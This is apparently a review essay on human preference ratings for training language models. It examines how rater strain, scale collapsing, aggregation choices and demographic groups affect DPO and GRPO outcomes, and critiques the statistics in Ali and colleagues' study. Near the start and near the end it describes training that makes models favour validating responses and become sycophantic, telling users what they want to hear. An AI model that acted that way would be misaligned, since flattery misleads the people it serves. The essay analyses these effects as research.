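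Suppose a share f of judgments comes from raters in this state, and the state raises the probability of choosing the validating response by δ. The overall rate of choosing it then rises by fδ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and Bradley-Terry training gives the validating response a reward 0.12 higher than the other response's. Reinforcement learning can magnify this gap: with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the odds of producing the validating response instead of the other would rise by a factor of about 3.3.

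Raters who share an employer and a workload may also shift together. If they work in groups of 200 and their judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimated preference rate less precise but does not change the average shift of 3 points. Both the shift and the correlation are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for preference raters.

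Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis and a plan to test it, but they have no results yet. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing responses. In their proposed audit, they would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure features such as how much a response validates the user's feelings before suggesting what to do.

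A planned pilot would test these measures on three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released language model. It could show whether the measures are reliable, but not whether raters' states affect their judgments. GPT-4o, rather than human raters, judged the new comparisons used to train one of the stages.

A direct test would need rater identities, timestamps and a record of what each person had recently seen. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would expect raters' preferences to drift within a session as distressing prompts accumulate, even after controlling for changes in topic, instructions and the models being judged. Showing raters the same pairs early and late in a session, in random order, would help separate this drift from changes in the material.

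## Changing the rating scale and testing the trained model

Most of the experiments so far measure labels or reward models, but users interact with the language model trained with them, and its answers may not improve even when training succeeds. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes attempts to train a small Brazilian-Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests using direct preference optimization (DPO). In one attempt, the model learned to rank nearly all its training pairs correctly, but its answers did not change.

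In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) converted one set of human ratings into several training sets, trained language models on each, and scored the models' answers.

### The ratings and the models

The researchers recruited 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany through Prolific, an online research platform. The prompts all concerned gender and came from datasets used to test models for harmful or biased answers. Wizard-Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model without safety filtering, wrote the responses under five settings. In one, the researchers added no instruction. In the others, they instructed the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person or with a focus on equality.

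Each rater judged five responses drawn at random from a pool of 1,761. They used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that each response was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive, stereotypically biased or helpful. This produced 5,475 ratings per attribute, or about three per response. Raters disagreed at least slightly in 85% of cases.

Ali and colleagues trained seven "uncensored" models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, mostly with DPO. Its loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss:

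$$-\log\sigma\bigl(s(y_c)-s(y_r)\bigr),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} .$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes response y to prompt x, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the original model writes it. Training therefore makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers for toxicity, from 0 to 1, and marked each as emotionally aware or not. The effects below are changes from the untrained models, pooled over all seven.

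### Collapsing five points to two

For a three-point scale, the researchers merged "strongly disagree" with "disagree" and "strongly agree" with "agree". For a binary scale, they also removed the neutral ratings.

| Scale | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Five points | −0.242 |
| Three points | −0.225 |
| Two points | −0.198 |

The five-point scale reduced toxicity by 22% more than the binary scale. The difference of 0.044 has a p-value of 0.0141, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.08, or an extra reduction of about 5% to 40%. Ali and colleagues call the five-point scale's advantage over the three-point scale marginal, but they report almost the same p-value for it, 0.0140, so one of the figures may be a misprint.

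Collapsing the rating scale changes the training data. Suppose five responses to one prompt have toxicity ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the less toxic response in each pair wins. Merging 1 with 2 and 4 with 5 turns two pairs into ties. Removing the neutral rating then eliminates the four pairs that include the response rated 3.

| Scale | Pairs with a winner | Average gap in original points | Wins minus losses, for ratings 1 to 5 |
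|---|---|---|---|
| Five points | 10 | 2.0 | +4, +2, 0, −2, −4 |
| Three points | 8 | 2.25 | +3, +3, 0, −3, −3 |
| Two points | 4 | 3.0 | +2, +2, none, −2, −2 |

DPO ignores the size of the gap between ratings, but the number of wins preserves some information about it, as with the Borda count. At the start of training, every pair pushes equally hard, so the total push toward a response is proportional to its wins minus its losses. On the five-point scale, training therefore pushes twice as hard toward the response rated 1 as toward the one rated 2. On the two-point scale, it pushes equally toward both, so the model cannot learn that one is less toxic.

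One advantage of the binary scale is that it leaves only pairs at least two points apart, whose order is probably the most reliable.

The raters always used a five-point scale. The experiment therefore measures what a developer loses by collapsing ratings afterward, which may differ from the effect of giving people only two options. On a two-point scale, someone who would have chosen "neutral" has to choose one of the two options, whereas in this experiment their rating is discarded. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that future studies should collect ratings on each scale directly.

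### More pairs or better pairs

The five-point scale's advantage may come simply from more training data. In the example, it supplies two and a half times as many pairs as the binary scale, and Ali and colleagues do not report the number of pairs or describe controlling for it. All the models start without safety filtering, so training longer on any reasonable pairs might make them less toxic. A fairer test would be to train the five-point model on a random subset of its pairs, as many as the binary model had.

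*RA-DPO* (2026), a study of sexism detection, used controls of this kind. It ranked training pairs by a mix of annotator agreement and model confidence, and its results supported earlier findings that subsets chosen by a score rarely do better than random subsets of the same size. If that also holds for toxicity ratings, the amount of data could matter more than which pairs a scale preserves.

The pairs are also likely to be noisy. Each rater saw five random responses, so few raters scored two responses to the same prompt. Even if the pool contained all five versions of every prompt, there would be only about 25 such cases on average among the 1,095 raters. Nearly every training pair must therefore combine ratings from two people. Some people rate more harshly than others, which adds random error that can easily reverse a one-point gap. Finer scales might help more if the same person had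 rated both responses.

A developer could also train with a loss that uses the size of the gap. Whitfill and Slocum did this when they trained a language model on the amounts their raters would pay. On held-out pairs, the gaps between the model's scores matched these amounts with 56% less squared error than DPO's did, which is unsurprising because DPO does not use the amounts. They also report that models trained with the amounts did better on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard, which is more persuasive evidence.

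### Voting, averaging and keeping every rating

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the five-point scale and changed how they handled disagreement. The middle column shows what each strategy would do with a response that three raters scored 1, 2 and 5 for toxicity.

| Strategy | Training label | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 2 and 5 separately | −0.242 |
| Average and round | 3 | −0.229 |
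| Majority vote | 1, 2 or 5 at random | −0.158 |
| One rater chosen at random | 1, 2 or 5 at random | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | None, response dropped | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting. In the researchers' tests, it also performed better than random selection and the consensus-based methods, but was comparable to averaging. They give no p-values for these comparisons in the text.

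Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority views. But averaging, which also reduces each response to one label, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Both methods use everyone's rating, so they may do better than majority voting because they reduce noise, whether or not the model learns anything about disagreement. The MultiPref experiments showed that a model can train on every label and still fail to identify which pairs people disagree on.

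Majority voting, which picks the most common rating and breaks ties at random, is also weak here because ties are frequent with about three raters and five possible ratings. In a tie, the vote amounts to picking one rater at random, which may explain why majority voting and random selection gave nearly the same result. With twenty raters per response, the vote would be more stable and its disadvantage might shrink.

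The poor result for unanimous ratings is probably due to a shortage of data. Annotators disagreed on 85% of the 1,761 responses, leaving only about 260. A DPO pair needs two responses to the same prompt, both with unanimous ratings. If unanimity on the two responses is independent, only about 2% of possible pairs qualify. If each prompt has up to five responses, there are at most about 3,500 possible pairs, so fewer than 100 would be left for training. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether agreed labels are better or worse than disputed ones.

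*Same Target, Different Basins* provides cleaner evidence against majority voting, although its labels are for images. Calibration error, the gap between a model's stated probabilities and how often its answers were right, was 0.082 when the model was trained on majority votes and 0.019 when it was trained on the full distribution of labels. Showing the model one annotator's label at a time worked about as well as giving it each label's share directly, provided that training covered the whole distribution.

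### Training on one group's ratings

Before training, Ali and colleagues estimated how ratings varied with country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity. They report that men had 18% lower odds than women of choosing a higher toxicity category instead of a lower one, and that Black raters had 44% higher odds than White raters of choosing a higher category for emotional awareness. If women have a 50% chance of choosing the higher toxicity category, men have about a 45% chance. For emotional awareness, a 50% chance among White raters corresponds to 59% among Black raters.

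The researchers then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings in each comparison. The intervals below are approximate and are derived from the reported p-values.

| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | −0.057 to −0.013 |
| Liberals' ratings minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | +0.012 to +0.086 |
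| White raters' minus Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | +0.019 to +0.073 |

Black and conservative raters had given higher scores for emotional awareness, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower. Leniency alone cannot explain this, because leniency shared by a whole group cancels out when two responses are compared. Their ratings may have bunched near the top of the scale, creating more ties and fewer training pairs. The data was limited in any case, since the 138 Black raters gave only 690 ratings per attribute, enough to cover about a third of the responses.

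Alternatively, these groups may value responses that GPT-4o-mini does not rate as emotionally aware. In that case, the lower score could mean the trained model had learned their preferences correctly. Telling the judge to take a group's perspective might not help. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that giving a language model judge a demographic profile moved its ratings toward a stereotype of the group rather than toward the group's own ratings.

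*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) also found that demographic groups differ systematically in what they prioritize when judging safety, and majority labels would hide these differences. But training a model for a population does not reliably make it more representative. *Population Fidelity* (2026) compared models with survey respondents and found that fine-tuning for Germany improved the match in 42.5% of comparisons across demographic groups and worsened it in 49.7%. Neither study repeats the experiments by Ali and colleagues, and there seems to be no direct replication yet.

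### DPO against GRPO

Ali and colleagues also compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO generates several responses to a prompt and rewards each by how far it exceeds the group's average. They used both methods to train on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together.

| Method | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
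|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.159 (p < 0.001) | +0.084 (p = 0.003) |
| GRPO | −0.020 (p = 0.045) | +0.029 (p = 0.034) |

DPO's effect on toxicity was about eight times as large. Its lead on emotional awareness is less certain, because the reported p-values imply a p-value of about 0.08 for the difference between the methods, if their errors are independent.

The comparison may reflect how the researchers supplied rewards to GRPO more than the algorithm itself. They converted toxicity ratings to fixed rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". But during GRPO training the model generates new responses that no human has rated, and the paper does not explain how the researchers assigned rewards to them. If they gave every new response to a prompt the same stored reward, each reward would equal the group's average and the model would learn nothing from the ratings.

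### Lower toxicity and faithfulness to raters

The study's main outcome is toxicity as scored by GPT-4o-mini. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. This check is too coarse to show that GPT-4o-mini can reliably detect a difference of 0.044. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) found that changing the scale language models use to score texts moved their scores by about a tenth of the scale's length and put one in five texts in a different category. A shift that affected every trained model equally would not change their order, but the 22% figure could still depend on the judge's scale. The evaluation format can affect the result, as it did when Bansal and colleagues' raters judged responses in two ways.

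Chance differences between training runs are another concern. Ali and colleagues removed random variation when generating answers, but they do not report repeating any training run with a different seed. Using seven base models helps, although several belong to the same families. The same model, trained on all the five-point ratings, also appears to have won both the scale and the disagreement experiments, since its general-knowledge scores are identical in the two sets of results. If those runs went well by chance, both findings would be inflated.

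Even a perfect toxicity score would not measure how well a model follows its raters. Toxicity also fell by about 0.146 in the models trained only on emotional-awareness ratings, as much as in those trained on one random toxicity rating per response, so much of the reduction does not require toxicity ratings. Any training that favored the empathetic responses over the patriarchal ones would probably have helped. A model that answered every prompt with the same polite refusal would also score well, whatever its raters preferred.

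A model that faithfully reflects its annotators' ratings may sometimes have to be more toxic by the judge's standard. If men see less toxicity in a response than women do, a model that follows men's ratings should be more likely to write it. Ali and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that models learn a group's values, but in their other experiments they treat lower toxicity as better alignment.

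*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) uses a more direct measure. It trains models on the survey answers of different demographic groups, with 30 pairs per group for each question, and tests whether the models match those groups' opinions on 265 questions left out of training. It also checks whether training makes the models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. For toxicity ratings, the equivalent would be to set aside some responses, ask each group to compare them, and test whether the model trained on that group's ratings favors the same ones.
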